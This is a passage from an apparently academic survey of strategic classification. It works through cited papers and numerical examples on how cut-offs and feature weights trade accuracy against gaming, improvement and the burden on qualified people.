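All the measures so far assume that changing features never makes anyone better qualified. Ashkezari and Ben-David (2026), in *Online Learning with Improving Agents*, give the example of people who join a gym to look healthier to a life insurer. The insurer may see the same gym membership whether or not they exercise.

Kleinberg and Raghavan ask when a rule can lead people to choose the useful kind of effort. In their classroom example, a unit of studying adds 2 points to both the test and homework marks, while a unit of cheating on the test or copying homework adds 3 points to that mark alone. If the two marks count equally, the student studies, because studying raises both. More generally, if the test has weight β and the homework has weight 1 − β, a unit of studying adds 2 points to the overall grade, a unit of cheating adds 3β and a unit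 of copying adds 3(1 − β), so studying is at least as good as either alternative when β is between 1/3 and 2/3.

Now suppose that a unit of studying adds only 1 point to each mark. The student could get the same marks from a third of a unit of cheating and a third of a unit of copying, and would have a third of a unit left over to raise them further. No choice of weights can then make studying worthwhile, and neither can any more elaborate rule that never penalises a higher mark and always rewards raising at least one of them. In general, the test is to add up how much of each kind of bad effort would replace one unit of studying. In the first case the total is 2/3 + 2/3 = 4/3, so replacing studying takes more effort than studying itself and the teacher can induce it. In the second case the total is 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3, so the teacher can't induce studying because replacing it takes less effort.

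Kleinberg and Raghavan extend this test to any number of activities and marks. They prove that if any rule of this kind can induce a given mix of efforts, a weighted sum of the marks can too. Finding suitable weights requires knowing how quickly each activity raises each mark. A teacher who underestimates how easy it is to cheat may choose weights that reward cheating.

These results assume that people benefit from every extra point. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) instead studies pass-or-fail rules, and people who may not fully understand the rule or which activities affect which features. Under a pass-or-fail rule, what people do also depends on how far they are from the cut-off. In *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), people can improve, game or do nothing. When improvement is moderately demanding, it isn't worthwhile for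 people far below the cut-off. People who are closer prefer it to gaming if neither would guarantee acceptance. But some who are close enough for improvement to guarantee acceptance take a chance on gaming because it is easier.

### Choosing a rule to raise quality

A decision-maker might care more about improving people than about classifying them. *Maximizing Welfare with Incentive-Aware Evaluation Mechanisms* (2020) looks for the rule that produces the highest average quality after people respond to it. Quality depends on many features, and the decision-maker sees only some of them. An insurer, for example, may see a driver's training and speed records but not all of their habits.

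If quality is a weighted sum of features and the reward rises steadily with the score, the best linear rule weights each visible feature in proportion to its effect on quality. The decision-maker doesn't need to know anything about the people being scored, since they all respond in the same way.

This no longer works with a cut-off, because only people just below it respond. The paper constructs a case in which quality depends equally on three features and the decision-maker sees only the second and third. Everyone starts at zero on the first two, and values of the third are spread evenly. Say the third ranges from −1 to 1 and people will move at most 0.2 to be accepted. If the rule weights the two visible features equally, only people in a narrow band respond. If it uses only the second feature, with a cut-off of 0.2, everyone moves by 0.2 and average quality rises at least ten times as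 much.

The second feature could not have helped the decision-maker predict quality, because everyone started with the same value. Once everyone has moved, the rule that best raises quality in this case accepts them all, so it cannot tell better people from worse ones.

### Accuracy when people really improve

A decision that would have been wrong before a person improved can be correct afterward. In *PAC Learning with Improvements*, Attias, Blum and colleagues (2025) therefore judge each decision against the person after they respond. Under this definition, a rule learned from limited data can have zero error, which standard learning theory allows only in trivial cases.

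Suppose that people who score at least 60 on a hiring test can do the job, people below 60 can't, and anyone can raise their score and their skill by up to 10 points. A firm that doesn't know the true cut-off estimates it as 66. People between 56 and 66 study until they reach 66, by which time they can do the job. People below 56 can't reach 66 and aren't qualified. The firm makes no mistakes, and would make none with any cut-off from 60 to 70.

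If the changes were gaming, a cut-off of 66 would let in unqualified people from 56 to 60, and only the fully shifted cut-off of 70 would be exactly right. Genuine improvement gives the firm a margin for error. However, people between 60 and 66, who were already qualified, now have to do extra work to be hired. Attias and colleagues don't count that effort as an error, but it would add to the social burden.

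Setting the cut-off too low is more dangerous than setting it too high. With a cut-off of 57, everyone from 47 up to 57 would study just enough to reach 57 and be hired without being able to do the job. In experiments on three real datasets and one synthetic one, Attias and colleagues found that cautious models often started with more errors than other models, but their errors fell quickly, sometimes to zero, as people became able to improve further.

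Sharma and Sun (2025), in *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents*, work out when caution is enough. Besides a standard limit on the rules' complexity, the main requirement is that a strictest rule fitting the data exists whenever the data include at least one unqualified person. If qualified people form a box in the space of features, the strictest rule is the smallest box that contains all the known qualified cases.

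Some classes of rules have no strictest member. Suppose the qualified scores may form two separate ranges, and the data show qualified people at 30, 50 and 70 and an unqualified person at 90. The gap could be between 30 and 50 or between 50 and 70. If the learner puts it in the wrong place, the rule may accept a score at which people are unqualified, and others may then move to that score. Attias and colleagues construct such a case, where no amount of data can bring the expected error below 25%, even though the same rules are easy to learn when nobody moves.

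Ashkezari and Ben-David study a learner that meets people one at a time and can change its rule for each. They prove that, with the best strategy, it never needs to make more mistakes than it would if nobody could improve. The learner can always publish a rule that accepts, at most, the person's current features, so that the person gains nothing by changing them. It may also make far fewer mistakes. If every applicant can take a course certain to make them qualified, a rule that accepts only people who have taken it never makes a mistake, even if nobody could have predicted who was qualified beforehand. The guarantee depends on seeing each person's original features before setting the rule, which a school with one published admissions policy can't do.

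### The frontier with improvement as a third aim

Adding improvement as a third measure makes it harder for one rule to dominate another, because it must now be at least as good on all three. In the table of invented rules, B dominated C on accuracy and expenditure. If C leads people to study and B doesn't, B no longer dominates C, and C returns to the frontier. A rule that was already on the frontier can drop off only if another rule ties with it on the first two measures and beats it on the third. Adding measures therefore usually leaves more rules on the frontier, and choosing among them takes more judgement.

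The original measures change too. Suppose 0.035 of the 0.04 that people spend under C goes on study that makes them better qualified. Gaming expenditure is then only 0.005, less than under D. C is also more accurate than D, so it now dominates D on the original two measures.

Accuracy needs the same correction. Suppose that in the one-score example, people who raise their score to x′ really do become qualified with probability x′. With a cut-off of 0.7, the fifth of the population that moves ends up with a 70% chance of being qualified instead of 60% on average. The rule's accuracy, judged after these changes, is

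∫₀^0.5 (1 − x) dx + 0.2 × 0.7 + ∫_0.7^1 x dx = 0.375 + 0.14 + 0.255 = 0.77.

The share of the whole population that is qualified rises from 50% to 52%. People spend the same 0.02 each on average as before, but the spending now makes some of them qualified. A cut-off of 0.5 raises the share by the same two points, with accuracy of 73%. Here the rule that is more accurate after gaming is also more accurate after improvement, and it produces just as much improvement.

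The aims sometimes conflict. Xie and Zhang (2024), in *Non-linear Welfare-Aware Strategic Learning*, consider accuracy, improvement and a third aim, that the rule should not underestimate people. They measure clean accuracy, meaning accuracy before anyone responds. In one of their examples, an employer can hire people who are underqualified or overqualified, and the chance that someone with ability x suits the job is 4x(1 − x), which peaks at x = 0.5. The employer publishes this chance as its score, so its assessments are perfect. Everyone has ability 0.4 and therefore a 96% chance of suiting the job. They know only how fast the score rises at 0.4, and assume it will keep rising at that rate. With a cost equal to the squared distance moved, they move to 0.8, so the perfectly accurate rule lowers everyone's chance of suiting the job to 64%.

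Xie and Zhang prove that a single rule is guaranteed to be best at being accurate, encouraging improvement and not underestimating people only if the decision-maker can use the true formula for quality and people know enough about the rule to respond to it correctly. In their experiments, the conflicts between these aims varied with the data. On German credit records, more improvement came with slightly lower accuracy. On Californian income records, more improvement did not reduce accuracy, but the rule underestimated people more.

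Shrivastava and colleagues compared three ways of training a classifier on another set of income data. An ordinary classifier that ignored people's responses led 4,091 people in the test data to change their features, of whom 1,330 became qualified, and its error after these changes was 40.6%. A classifier that treated every response as gaming led 794 people to change, of whom 725 became qualified, and its error was 19.5%. One that allowed for improvement led 2,640 people to change, of whom 2,310 became qualified, and its error was 6.4%. Someone who measured gaming by the share of people who change their features would have preferred the second classifier to the third, even though the third was more accurate and more than three times as many people became qualified under it.

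The improvements in this experiment were simulated. Shrivastava and colleagues assumed that anyone who changes their features becomes as likely to be qualified as people who had those features originally. This is reasonable for a job applicant who completes a useful course, but not for the families with attics full of unread books. Their children would count as improved because, in the old data, children from homes with that many books did well at school.

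## Moving the cut-off on a single score

When changing features doesn't make anyone better qualified, the simplest defence against gaming is a higher cut-off. In the one-score example, raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.7 brought accuracy after gaming back to 75% but nearly tripled the social burden. Milli and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions about how hard it is to change features, the same conflict between accuracy and social burden arises however many features a rule uses.

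### Reducing any rule to a cut-off

The proof begins by replacing a person's features with one number, the outcome likelihood. This is the probability that someone with those features is qualified:

ℓ(x) = P(y = 1 given x).

In the one-score example, the outcome likelihood is simply the score. Milli and colleagues then assume that costs are "outcome monotonic", which means three things:

- Moving to features with the same or a lower likelihood costs nothing.
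- Moving to a higher likelihood costs something, and the higher the target, the more it costs.
- Reaching a given target costs more for people who start lower.

The idea is that paying back loans is harder than going bankrupt. Under these assumptions, the cost of a move depends only on the likelihoods at its start and end points.

Any rule then works like a cut-off at the lowest likelihood it accepts. Suppose a lender accepts only applicants whose likelihood of repaying is between 0.6 and 0.65 or above 0.9. An applicant at 0.7 can drop to 0.65 for free and get the loan. An applicant at 0.5 will aim for 0.6, because any other accepted point costs more. After gaming, the lender accepts the same people as it would with a plain cut-off of 0.6, at the same cost to each applicant. The two rules therefore have the same accuracy after gaming and the same social burden.

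Assuming outcome-monotonic costs is a strong assumption when there are several features. It rules out one feature being easier to fake than another that is equally informative. Milli and colleagues mention a social network that should give little weight to a page's "likes" because they are easy to game. If costs were outcome-monotonic, reducing that weight would achieve nothing, since every way of reaching a given likelihood would cost the same. The theorem therefore applies much better to a decision-maker with a single score than to one who can choose among features.

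*Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) gives an example outside the theorem's assumptions, a simulation of people with two features and straight-line costs. A published linear rule, the usual kind of strategic classifier, reached 88.4% accuracy after gaming. When people knew only that one of three rules would apply, accuracy rose to 99.2% and the social burden was lower.

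### Why accuracy has one peak and burden keeps rising

Milli and colleagues' theorem describes what happens as the cut-off rises. Accuracy after gaming climbs to a single peak and then declines, possibly with flat stretches on the way. Social burden never falls, and any two cut-offs that differ in accuracy also differ in burden. The proof has five steps:

1. Anyone who can afford to reach a high cut-off can also afford to reach a lower one. Raising the cut-off therefore only removes people from the accepted group and never adds any.
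2. Removing people improves accuracy if they are less likely than not to be qualified, and reduces it if they are more likely than not to be.
3. A cut-off below 0.5 accepts everyone whose likelihood is at least 0.5, along with some people below that. Raising it to 0.5 removes only people from the second group, so accuracy can't fall. The peak must be at 0.5 or higher.
4. As the cut-off rises further, the people with the lowest likelihoods drop out first. Accuracy improves until the next person to drop out has an even chance of being qualified. This is the commitment optimum, the highest cut-off that someone with a likelihood of 0.5 can afford to reach. Past that point, each increase removes people who are probably qualified.
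5. A higher cut-off never makes acceptance cheaper for anyone, so the average cost can't fall. If two cut-offs differ in accuracy, some people can afford only the lower one, and the higher one would cost them more. The model gives everyone some chance of being qualified, so the average over qualified people rises as well.

The conflict holds only up to the peak. A decision-maker whose cut-off is already too high can improve both measures by lowering it, although Milli and colleagues' abstract describes the conflict as applying to any increase in accuracy.

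### The trade-off in the one-score example

With a budget of 0.2 and a cut-off t between 0.2 and 1, the rule accepts everyone whose original score was at least t − 0.2. The two measures are then

accuracy after gaming = 0.5 + (t − 0.2) − (t − 0.2)²

social burden = t³/3.

| Cut-off | Accuracy after gaming | Social burden |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 66% | 0.021 |
| 0.5 | 71% | 0.042 |
| 0.6 | 74% | 0.072 |
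| 0.7 | 75% | 0.114 |
| 0.8 | 74% | 0.171 |
| 0.9 | 71% | 0.243 |

Above 0.7, both measures get worse. A cut-off of 0.8 is exactly as accurate as one of 0.6, but its burden is more than twice as high.

As the cut-off rises towards 0.7, each equal step adds less accuracy and more burden than the one before. Moving from 0.5 to 0.6 raises accuracy by three percentage points and burden by 0.030, while moving from 0.6 to 0.7 raises accuracy by one point and burden by 0.042. Moving from 0.69 to 0.7 adds only a hundredth of a percentage point of accuracy and about 0.005 of burden. Because accuracy is almost level near its peak while burden is still rising, a decision-maker who cares about burden at all should set the cut-off below 0.7.

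Where to stop depends on how much burden matters. Suppose the decision-maker maximises accuracy minus λ times the burden, where λ is the weight on burden. Setting the derivative to zero gives

1.4 − 2t = λt².

If λ, the weight on burden, is 1, an extra 0.01 of burden is as bad as losing one percentage point of accuracy, and the best cut-off is about 0.55. If λ is 0.5, the best cut-off is about 0.61. If λ is 1.6, it is 0.5, and for any larger λ it is lower.

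Milli and colleagues describe the available trade-offs as an interval from the best cut-off without gaming, here 0.5, to the commitment optimum, here 0.7. Dominance explains the upper end but not the lower end. A cut-off of 0.4 is less accurate than 0.5 but has half the burden, so neither dominates the other. By the strict definition, the frontier contains every cut-off above 0.2 and up to 0.7, plus a cut-off of 0, which accepts everyone and burdens nobody. The interval starts at 0.5 because Milli and colleagues use the choice of a decision-maker who ignores gaming as their baseline.

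### When the measure is spending instead of burden

If gaming expenditure replaces social burden as the measure, a cut-off of 0.7 dominates every other cut-off from 0.2 to 1, including 0.5, because expenditure is 0.02 per person across that range. The only other option on the frontier is to treat everyone alike, which leads to no spending and is right half the time. The decision-maker can reach intermediate trade-offs only by choosing between these two options at random.

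Milli and colleagues report that their trade-off still holds if average net benefit replaces burden, and if either measure covers everyone instead of only the qualified. Gaming expenditure behaves differently as a measure because a higher cut-off makes some people give up and spend nothing, even though they are worse off.

Expenditure is constant in this example only because scores are spread evenly. Suppose instead that they cluster in the middle, with a density that rises linearly from 0 at a score of 0 to 2 at 0.5, then falls linearly back to 0 at 1. The best cut-off is still 0.7.

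| Cut-off | Accuracy after gaming | Gaming expenditure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60.8% | 0.029 |
| 0.7 | 66.7% | 0.035 |
| 0.8 | 64.9% | 0.027 |

A cut-off of 0.8 now dominates 0.5, and neither 0.7 nor 0.8 dominates the other. Raising the cut-off to 0.8 moves the range of scores where gaming is worthwhile away from the middle, where many people score, so fewer people game. On this measure, a cut-off above the commitment optimum can be efficient, which the theorem rules out when the measure is social burden.

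### A larger shared budget

If everyone's budget is B, the best cut-off is 0.5 + B. When B is more than 0.5, that cut-off would be above the top of the scale, so the best available cut-off is 1, and accuracy is 0.5 + B(1 − B).

| Budget | Best cut-off | Accuracy after gaming | Gaming expenditure | Social burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 75% | 0 | 0.042 |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 75% | 0.020 | 0.114 |
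| 0.4 | 0.9 | 75% | 0.080 | 0.243 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 75% | 0.125 | 0.333 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 74% | 0.180 | 0.333 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 66% | 0.320 | 0.333 |

A decision-maker who watched only accuracy would notice nothing until the budget passed 0.5. By then, the average person would be spending 0.125 on gaming, more than six times as much as with a budget of 0.2. Average spending rises with the square of the budget (B²/2) because a larger budget leads more people to move and to move further.

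Hikri and Rosenfeld describe it as a known result that the best accuracy after gaming equals the best clean accuracy. It holds in their model for any budget because features can take any value, so the decision-maker can always raise the cut-off further.

People may also be able to move further because gaming has become cheaper, even if their budgets haven't grown. Suppose acceptance is worth 1 and moving costs α per unit of distance, so people will move up to 1/α. If α is 10, they move up to 0.1, the best cut-off is 0.6 and the burden is 10 × 0.072 = 0.72. If α falls to 4, the best cut-off rises to 0.75, but the burden falls to 0.56 because each unit of distance costs less. If α falls to 2, the cut-off rises to 1 and the burden goes back up to 0.67. As gaming gets cheaper, the burden on qualified people can therefore fall at first, even though the decision-maker raises the cut-off in response.

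### Reasons to stop between the extremes

Milli and colleagues argue that most earlier work focused on the two ends of their interval, and that the right choice usually lies between them. They don't offer a formula, but they give examples in which either extreme would be a mistake.

A decision-maker might drop a feature that is expensive for people to supply and adds little accuracy. For example, standardised tests can cost university applicants hundreds of dollars, so a university might stop requiring them if its admissions decisions would be nearly as good without them.

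Disaster relief is another example. The qualified people are those who need help, and they may find it very hard to change their application, which is a reason to keep the cut-off low. But aid organisations have limited resources, so every payment to someone who gamed the rule leaves less for others, and ignoring gaming would also be a mistake.

The third is a new rule that people haven't yet learned to game. Milli and colleagues also show that a higher cut-off can widen the gap in burden between advantaged and disadvantaged groups.

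### Cut-offs when neither side moves first

If both sides choose at once, a cut-off is a Nash equilibrium only if the decision-maker would still want it after seeing how people respond. With a budget of 0.2, a cut-off t has to meet three conditions:

- People who start above t must be more likely than not to be qualified, so t must be at least 0.5.
- People who start too low to reach t must be more likely than not to be unqualified. They start below t − 0.2, so t can be at most 0.7.
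- The people who move all end up at t, where the decision-maker can't tell them apart. Their original scores average t − 0.1, so accepting them makes sense only if t is at least 0.6.

The Nash cut-offs therefore run from 0.6 to 0.7. Milli and colleagues prove that Nash cut-offs form an interval ending at the commitment optimum if costs are continuous and the population includes people at every likelihood from 0 to 1.

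They see this as a reason to prefer Nash equilibria. Brückner and colleagues had already argued for them because real people don't respond perfectly, which makes the commitment optimum too cautious. Milli and colleagues add that every other Nash cut-off has a lower social burden. In the example, the lowest one reduces accuracy by only one percentage point and the burden from 0.114 to 0.072.

Here the commitment optimum is also a Nash equilibrium. With the cut-off at 0.7, 60% of the people who moved are qualified and each person below the cut-off is probably unqualified, so the decision-maker has no reason to change it. In Frankel and Kartik's model, by contrast, the decision-maker is tempted to abandon the commitment optimum once people have responded to it.

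Retraining moves the cut-off to the other end of the interval. If the decision-maker starts at 0.5, only 40% of people at exactly 0.5 in the new data are qualified, so the best fit is a cut-off just above 0.5. People then move to the new cut-off, and the next retraining raises it again. This continues until the cut-off reaches 0.6, where half the movers are qualified. Accuracy there is one percentage point below the best possible.

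### When some people never game

*Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) proves that this stopping point exists only if everyone games. If even a small share of people never change their features, no cut-off is stable, and retraining swings between the best clean cut-off and a higher one.

When everyone games, no one scores just below the cut-off, so the decision-maker gains nothing by lowering it a little. If some people don't game, some of them still score just below it, and those above 0.5 are worth accepting. Suppose that 10% of people in the one-score example never game. Retraining raises the cut-off to just under 0.6. The decision-maker then gains more by accepting the non-gamers above 0.5 than by keeping out the gamers, so the cut-off drops back to 0.5. The gamers adjust to the new cut-off, and retraining starts raising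 it again.

Non-gamers also change the commitment optimum. If half the population never games, the best cut-off is 0.6, with 74% accuracy. A decision-maker who wrongly assumed that everybody games would choose 0.7, which has 73% accuracy and imposes a much higher burden. Jagadeesan and colleagues show that this problem is general. They consider all models in which nobody spends more on gaming than acceptance is worth and lowering the cut-off never causes an accepted person to be rejected. Under mild further conditions, assuming that everyone responds perfectly leads to the highest cut-off of all these models, and so to the highest burden.

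Real scores do not show the pattern expected if everyone responded perfectly, which is a spike at the cut-off and a gap just below it. Jagadeesan and colleagues point to American credit scores from 2003, which show no jump at 620, the cut-off lenders commonly used for their best rates. However, lenders may also have used other information and different cut-offs. Restaurant ratings on Yelp, which rounds them to the nearest half star, show no significant jump at the rounding points either. Scores on New York's high school exit exams did jump at the pass marks, but this was because teachers marking the exams raised borderline pupils' scores to a pass. The jumps disappeared after the state reformed its grading procedures.

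This evidence suggests that the exact figures for the commitment optimum are too high for most real populations. People may still be gaming without knowing exactly where the cut-off is or how much a given effort will raise their score.

### Many institutions competing

A single decision-maker can choose to be lenient towards qualified people, but competition may prevent this. *Population size effects on strategic classification dynamics* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2026) models a population of lenders, each with a medium or a high cut-off. Good applicants either apply as they are or spend something to strengthen their application. Bad applicants either spend a little to fake their information or spend more to become creditworthy. From time to time, a lender compares itself with another lender, or an applicant with another applicant of the same type, and tends to copy the other if it is doing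 better.

Lenders with medium cut-offs accept all these applicants, including the fakers. Lenders with high cut-offs accept only good applicants who have paid to strengthen their application. When half the applicants are good, the model spends nearly all its time in a state where every lender uses a high cut-off, every good applicant pays to meet it, and every bad applicant fakes but is rejected. The lenders make no mistakes, but the cost to good applicants is as high as the model allows.

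Medium cut-offs can survive if there are enough good applicants. Suppose a lender gains ρ from a good loan and loses λ on a bad one, and a share p of applicants are good. If good applicants don't adapt and bad ones fake, a medium cut-off earns pρ − (1 − p)λ per applicant, while a high one rejects everybody and earns nothing. The medium cut-off therefore does better when

p > λ/(λ + ρ).

With the paper's values of ρ = 15 and λ = 50, the state that is better for good applicants requires more than 77% of applicants to be good. In that state, lenders also accept every faker, so it is less accurate.

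The number of lenders also affects how common each cut-off is. When 80% of applicants are good and the total population is 300, medium cut-offs are more common than high ones if there are 100 lenders. High cut-offs are considerably more common with 10 lenders than with 100, but they peak at around 30. In a small group, one lender's chance switch to a high cut-off can spread to all the others more easily, but such switches happen less often.

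Couto and colleagues also gave medium lenders a perfect way to detect faking. Bad applicants then had a reason to improve, and good ones no longer had to pay. With 100 lenders and half the applicants good, the model spent almost all its time in this state, but with 10 lenders it still spent about 14% of its time in the strict state.

The model supports Milli and colleagues' worry about burden, but it can't show whether lenders would settle on a compromise, because it has only two cut-offs. Couto and colleagues suggest allowing a continuous range of cut-offs in future work. Their measure of social cost is simpler than social burden, since it counts the share of good applicants who pay to adapt, not how much they would have to spend.

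*Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025), an earlier version of the model by the same team, assumes unlimited numbers of lenders and applicants. It tests another remedy, in which strict lenders tell rejected applicants how to qualify and accept those who really improve. From an even starting mix, bad applicants all eventually improve, but good ones still have to spend resources on adapting. From a starting point with more medium lenders and more applicants improving, the cut-offs never settle. Medium lenders attract fakers, so lenders become stricter, and bad applicants improve in response. Meanwhile, strict lenders lose good applicants who won't spend resources on adapting, so cut-offs come down again and the faking returns.

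## Choosing how much weight each feature gets

A decision-maker who scores people on several features can resist gaming by putting less weight on the features that are easiest to change. When the decision is a matter of degree, such as an interest rate or a search ranking, this gives cost-benefit agents less reason to game. But it also makes less use of what those features reveal about people, so the decision-maker must decide how far to reduce the weights.

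### Natural action and gaming ability

Frankel and Kartik study the simplest case, which has one feature and a graded decision. Each person has a natural action η, the value their feature would take if the decision didn't depend on that feature. Each person also has a gaming ability γ, which covers skill, resources and willingness to game. For a website, η might be how relevant the site is to a search, and γ how good its owners are at search engine optimisation.

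The decision-maker sees only the feature x and sets the decision

Y = βx + β₀,

where β is the weight and β₀ is a constant, the intercept. People want Y to be as high as possible, but raising x by d costs them d²/(2γ). Their best move is d = βγ, so the decision-maker sees

x = η + βγ.

These are cost-benefit agents with quadratic costs, as in the earlier table, except that some can now game the feature more easily than others. Frankel and Kartik also include a factor m, set to 1 here, for how easily everyone can manipulate the feature.

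The decision-maker wants Y to match η. The model measures accuracy by the average squared difference between them, called the loss, and a lower loss means higher accuracy.

If everyone had the same gaming ability, the decision-maker could cancel out the gaming by lowering the intercept. Differences in gaming ability cause the damage, because a person with x = 7 may have started at 6 and moved by 1, or started at 4 and moved by 3.

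The loss has two parts. Lost information is the error that would remain even if the decision-maker used x in the best possible way. Misallocation is the extra error from using x in some other way. (With linear rules, "the best possible way" means the best straight-line fit.)

### Why the best weight is below the fixed point

Suppose η and γ both have a variance of 1 and are uncorrelated, and that the decision-maker always chooses the best intercept. The loss is then

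(1 − β)² + β⁴.

The first term arises because the decision reflects only a fraction β of the true differences between people. The second comes from gaming, which shifts a person's feature by βγ. The rule multiplies this shift by β again, so the decision shifts by β²γ, which has a variance of β⁴.

A naive decision-maker looks at data from before anyone gamed, when x equalled η, and chooses a weight of 1. Once people respond, x has a variance of 1 + β², of which only 1 comes from true differences. The best fit to the new data is therefore a weight of 1/(1 + β²). The retraining fixed point is the weight that reproduces itself:

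β = 1/(1 + β²), which gives β ≈ 0.68.

The commitment optimum minimises the loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives

2β³ + β = 1, so β ≈ 0.59.

Frankel and Kartik report these three weights. The losses in the table follow from their formulas.

| Rule | Weight | Lost information | Misallocation | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the feature | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Commitment optimum | 0.59 | 0.258 | 0.031 | 0.289 |
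| Retraining fixed point | 0.68 | 0.318 | 0 | 0.318 |
| Naive | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Misallocation is zero at the fixed point, because the rule is the best fit to its own data. Since zero is the minimum, a small change in the weight barely increases misallocation. Lost information, however, falls steadily as the weight falls. Lowering the weight by 0.01 from the fixed point reduces lost information by about 0.0064 and adds only about 0.0004 of misallocation. Economists call this a first-order gain against a second-order loss. If the change is small enough, the gain is proportional to it while the loss is proportional to its square, so some reduction always helps.

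By the same reasoning, the decision-maker shouldn't drop the feature. Lost information is at its minimum when the weight is zero, so raising the weight slightly loses little information and removes a lot of misallocation.

In this example, most of the improvement over the naive rule comes from retraining, which reduces the loss from 1 to 0.318. Commitment reduces the loss by another 9%, but it requires keeping the weight at 0.59 even though the best fit to the new data is 0.74, which is higher than the fixed point.

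The optimal weight and the fixed-point weight move further apart, in relative terms, as gaming becomes more of a problem. Frankel and Kartik measure the severity of gaming by k, which is m times the standard deviation of gaming ability, divided by the standard deviation of natural actions. When gaming ability and natural actions are uncorrelated, the optimal weight is close to the fixed-point weight if k is small, and falls towards 79% of it as k grows.

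Retraining may not reach the fixed point. *Performative Prediction* proves that it does when the data respond weakly enough to the rule and the problem is well behaved. In Frankel and Kartik's model with uncorrelated characteristics, retraining from a nearby weight converges to the fixed point only if k is below 2. With k = 3, a decision-maker who starts with the naive weight and keeps retraining ends up alternating between weights of about 0.13 and 0.87. When the weight is low, people game the feature less, so the data it produces are more informative and the next fit sets a high weight. People then game the feature heavily, and the following fit sets a low weight again.

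### When everyone games equally well

Gaming can destroy information even when everyone is equally good at it, provided the feature has a maximum. Frankel and Kartik show this with a feature people either have or lack, such as a certificate. Suppose half of people are qualified and have the certificate, and the other half are unqualified but can fake it at a cost of 0.3. The decision-maker gives each person a rating, which should be 1 for the qualified and 0 for the unqualified.

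The naive rule gives 1 to people with a certificate and 0 to people without. Everybody then has a certificate, and the loss is 0.5. At the retraining fixed point, the rating for a certificate falls to 0.5 because half its holders are qualified, and the loss is 0.25. People still fake certificates, because faking costs 0.3 and raises their rating by 0.5.

The commitment optimum gives a rating of 0.65 with a certificate and 0.35 without. The difference is 0.3, so nobody gains by faking. Every rating is off by 0.35, for a loss of 0.35² ≈ 0.12. In this example, the flatter rule stops gaming completely and is twice as accurate as the fixed point. It would fail against hard-budget agents with a budget of 0.3, who would fake a certificate for any increase in their rating.

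### When quality and gaming ability are related

Quality and gaming ability may be correlated. Frankel and Kartik give the example of college admissions, where richer families can pay for both better schooling and more test preparation. The correlation makes gaming less harmful, because a high score reached partly by gaming is still a sign of a good candidate. When k = 1, raising the correlation from 0 to 0.5 increases the best weight only slightly, from 0.59 to 0.61, but halves the loss at that weight, from 0.289 to 0.145. When k is below 0.75, a higher correlation lowers the best weight.

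A negative correlation is also plausible. Sellers who pay for fake reviews may be the same ones who cut corners on their products. Gaming then narrows the visible gap between good and bad sellers. If 2k is smaller than the size of the negative correlation, the best weight is above 1, which is more than the decision-maker would use if nobody gamed.

Suppose, for example, gaming ability falls by a quarter of a point for every point of quality. With a weight of 2, worse sellers inflate their ratings enough to halve the visible differences between sellers, and the weight restores them, so each seller gets the right decision. Frankel and Kartik show that retraining can do badly near this case. If the correlation is almost perfectly negative and k is just above 1/4, the commitment optimum is almost perfectly accurate, but the only fixed point is little better than ignoring the data. The weight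 there is about 4, and gaming has erased nearly all the differences between sellers.

There can be several fixed points when the correlation is negative, but the commitment optimum is still below every positive fixed point. This result can reverse if gaming ability is part of what the decision-maker wants to predict. For example, a student who is good at preparing for tests may also do well in later courses. A higher weight then has an advantage because it makes differences in gaming ability easier to see. With m = 1 and no correlation, the commitment optimum is above the fixed point if gaming ability makes up more than about 38% of the target.

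### Two features, one of them open to gaming

With a second feature that people can't game, the decision-maker has somewhere to move the weight. Here is a hypothetical example, computed from the definitions. The decision-maker wants to predict quality, which has a variance of 1, and has two measures of it:

- Feature a is quality plus noise with a variance of 1. Nobody can game it.
- Feature b is quality plus noise with a variance of 0.25. It is much more precise, but if its weight is w, each person raises it by w times their gaming ability, which has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1.

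Quality, noise and gaming ability are all uncorrelated. If the weight on a is v, the average squared error with the best intercept is

(1 − v − w)² + v² + w²/4 + w⁴.

The terms come from unused differences in quality, the noise in a, the noise in b and gaming. For any w, the best weight on a is v = (1 − w)/2. Substituting this gives

loss = (1 − w)²/2 + w²/4 + w⁴.

The average shift in feature b is w. With the same quadratic cost as before, a person with gaming ability γ spends w²γ/2, so average gaming expenditure is w²/2.

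| Rule | Weight on b | Weight on a | Loss | Average shift | Gaming expenditure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop b | 0 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| Cautious | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.276 | 0.30 | 0.045 |
| Commitment optimum | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.243 | 0.44 | 0.097 |
| Retraining fixed point | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.250 | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| Naive | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.364 | 0.67 | 0.222 |

The efficient frontier contains every weight on b from 0 to 0.44. In that range, more accuracy always means more gaming. Above 0.44, a higher weight lowers accuracy and increases gaming, so the commitment optimum dominates the fixed point and the naive rule. A weight of about 0.38 would match the fixed point's accuracy while cutting gaming expenditure from 0.125 to about 0.07.

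The naive rule's loss in the table applies only if the decision-maker has adjusted the intercept. With the old intercept, the rule overestimates everyone by an average of 0.44 and the loss rises to 0.56, which is worse than dropping feature b.

A decision-maker who starts with the naive weight and retrains repeatedly will use weights of 0.67, 0.42, 0.54, 0.48 and 0.51, and eventually settle at 0.50. The first retraining happens to bring the weight close to the commitment optimum, but later ones move it away.

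To fix this, *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (2024) proposes adding a small penalty on large weights, chosen so that retraining settles at the optimum. In this example, a penalty of about 0.19w² would make it settle at 0.44. Choosing the right penalty requires knowing how much gaming ability varies, which Björkegren and colleagues tried to measure in a field experiment. Penalties can also help retraining settle when people respond strongly to the rule. Hardt (2026) proves in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* that, with a suitable penalty, retraining converges towards the part of the target that the rule cannot influence, however small that part is.

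### Counting what people spend

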